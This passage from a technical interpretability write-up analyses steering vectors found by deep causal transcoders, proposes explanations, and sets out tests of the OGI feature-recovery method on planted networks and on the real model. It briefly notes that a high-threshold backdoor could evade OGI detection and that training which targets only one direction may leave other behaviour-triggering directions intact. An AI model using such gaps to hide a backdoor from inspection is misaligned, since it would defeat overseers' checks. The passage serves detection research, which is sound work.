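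Averaging 20 of the new vectors removed the effect completely, and averaging two preserved it only some of the time. This is evidence against the explanation that every vector overlaps slightly with a single true direction, because averaging would preserve the shared component, and the average should then work as well as any one vector. The size of the overlap doesn't rule out this explanation. The squared inner products of one direction with 800 orthogonal unit vectors add up to at most 1, so the typical overlap could be no more than 0.035, but that might be enough because the new vectors were about 20 units long and the original only 7.

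Goldman-Wetzler and Turner suggest that the model may represent a common concept many times, so that it can use whichever copy interferes least with everything else. They found many more vectors for code than for rarer behaviours, which is consistent with this explanation, but they noticed the difference only afterwards and doubt that a model would need 800 copies.

They also suggest that the vectors are artificial inputs that exploit the network in ways ordinary text never does. When they shortened the new vectors to 7 units, the effect disappeared. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how this could happen. They find that several common interventions push activations outside their natural range, and they construct small networks in which such activations produce the expected behaviour through a pathway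 that normal inputs never use. However, the code vectors worked across different prompts, and a search that merely exploited the network should have found similar numbers of vectors for every behaviour.

The sum-of-features model allows another explanation. Suppose n features have orthogonal input directions, squares as responses and the same output direction u:

F(x) = ((v_1 · x)² + … + (v_n · x)²) u

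The sum in brackets is the squared length of x's projection onto the space that the v_i span, so every direction in that space has the same effect. Shortening a vector from 20 units to 7 leaves 12 percent of the effect. Averaging two orthogonal vectors leaves half, and averaging 20 leaves 5 percent. This roughly matches what Goldman-Wetzler and Turner saw, but the formula doesn't explain why averaging three vectors produced a different behaviour. A good test would be to scale the average of 20 vectors up to the length of the original vectors, which the formula predicts would restore the full effect.

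If this explanation is right, the 800 vectors aren't 800 recoverable features. Any other set of perpendicular axes in the same space would give the same function, and Kruskal's condition fails because the output directions are all parallel.

The 240 directions from the DCT raise a similar puzzle. If they were copies of one true direction with independent noise, their average would be within about 5 degrees of it and should steer better than any of them. The average scored 9.80, better than the typical individual vector (7.85) but well below the best (14.19). The developers hypothesize that the model normally uses one primary direction, and that many secondary directions can trigger the same behaviour when someone adds them. This would also explain why removing the average worked so well. If they are right, training that deals only with the primary direction could leave the others in place,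 which matters for safety. The developers don't consider the question settled. They had also expected many input directions to lead to a few output directions, but in this run the output directions were less similar to one another than the input directions.

### Do derivatives describe only local behaviour?

If the Taylor series converges in a region, the derivatives of all orders at a point together determine the function throughout that region. OGI also evaluates F at distance R. Another objection to DCTs, that derivatives at a point describe a function only near that point, is therefore partly wrong.

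OGI gives no information about how the network behaves on inputs longer than R. For example, a feature with the response ReLU(v · x − 2R) is zero until v · x exceeds 2R. No input of length R or less can activate it, so its value and all its derivatives are zero at every point OGI queries. A backdoor with a high threshold could therefore go undetected, even if OGI worked well on other features.

F also depends on the prompts used to define it. The steering experiments tested new prompts, but mostly of the same kind as the originals. The arithmetic vector in *Power Steering* gives some idea of how far a local direction generalizes. It raised accuracy on two-digit addition from 0 to 71 percent and on chains of operations from 11 to 84 percent, but lowered it on harder word problems from 79 to 68 percent.

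### Testing the algorithm on a planted network

None of these experiments can measure recovery, because nobody knows the true directions. In a planted network they are known, and the test is cheap. Even with 4,096 dimensions and 512 features, evaluating a shallow network takes only about 4 million multiplications. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Set d and m to the values used on the language model.
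2. Choose how much the input directions overlap. Setting v_i = √c g + √(1 − c) r_i, where g is a shared unit vector and the r_i are random unit vectors perpendicular to it, gives inner products close to c. Do the same for the output directions.
3. Choose the strengths. Start with equal ones, then spread them out until the strongest is 100 times the weakest.
4. Choose the responses. Include some that flatten out and some that have thresholds, and add x itself to the output, as a language model does.
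5. Add an error term with structure, such as a small deep network with random weights, at several sizes.
6. Run OGI exactly as on the language model, including the calibration of R.
7. Pair each estimate with at most one true feature, so that three copies of one feature don't count as three recoveries.
8. Report the share of true features whose input and output directions both have a correlation above 0.9 with their estimates, and the share of estimates that match nothing.
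9. Repeat with at least ten random seeds, and change one setting at a time to find where recovery breaks down.

The threshold of 0.9 comes from Sharan and Valiant's experiments, but it is too loose when features overlap heavily. With c = 0.81, the shared vector g has a correlation of 0.9 with every feature, so an algorithm that found only g would appear to have found them all. A second threshold of 0.99, which allows an error of 8 degrees, would help. Sharan and Valiant also measured how closely the recovered factors reproduced the original tensor. Without noise, the true factors reproduce it exactly, so any remaining error means the algorithm is stuck.

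The developers' preliminary demonstration on a synthetic network succeeded, but it doesn't show how much overlap, inequality or error the method can tolerate.

A calculation suggests that overlap between input directions deserves particular attention. It assumes 512 equally strong exponential features with orthogonal output directions, and an inner product of 0.36 between every pair of input directions, like the average for the learned directions. With R = 1, an estimate that starts exactly at v_1 moves 52 degrees away in one step, because the other 511 features together outweigh the first. It settles near the shared vector g, 53 degrees from every feature. With R = 7, the estimate stays within about 2 degrees of v_1. Later estimates could do better even at R = 1, since orthogonalization removes most of the shared part before each update, but finding out how many do would require an actual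 run.

### Checking a result on the real model

The planted test shows which conditions OGI can handle. The next step is to fit several DCTs to the real model with different random projections, different prompts of the same kind and slightly different values of R, and count how many directions reappear. Suppose 70 percent of the estimates in each run are true features, each run finds them independently, and false estimates never repeat. Then about 49 percent of the directions in one run should reappear in another. A much lower figure would be a bad sign, while a high one would be encouraging but not conclusive, because an algorithm can return the same wrong answer every time, as the SVD does.

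A more direct check uses the formula for F. If the output directions are linearly independent, there is a vector q_i with q_i · u_i = 1 and q_i · u_j = 0 for every other feature. Taking the inner product of q_i with the output then isolates a single feature:

q_i · F(x) = σ_i(v_i · x) + q_i · error(x)

If the error is small and smooth, the gradient of this quantity should point along v_i or −v_i at every x where the response isn't flat. A researcher can compute q_i from the learned output directions, take its gradient at a few dozen inputs, and measure the angles between those gradients and the learned input direction. Each gradient takes one backward pass. If the gradients point in many different directions, either the estimates are wrong or this part of the model isn't close to a shallow network. Running the same check on planted networks with known errors would show roughly how much variation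 to expect.
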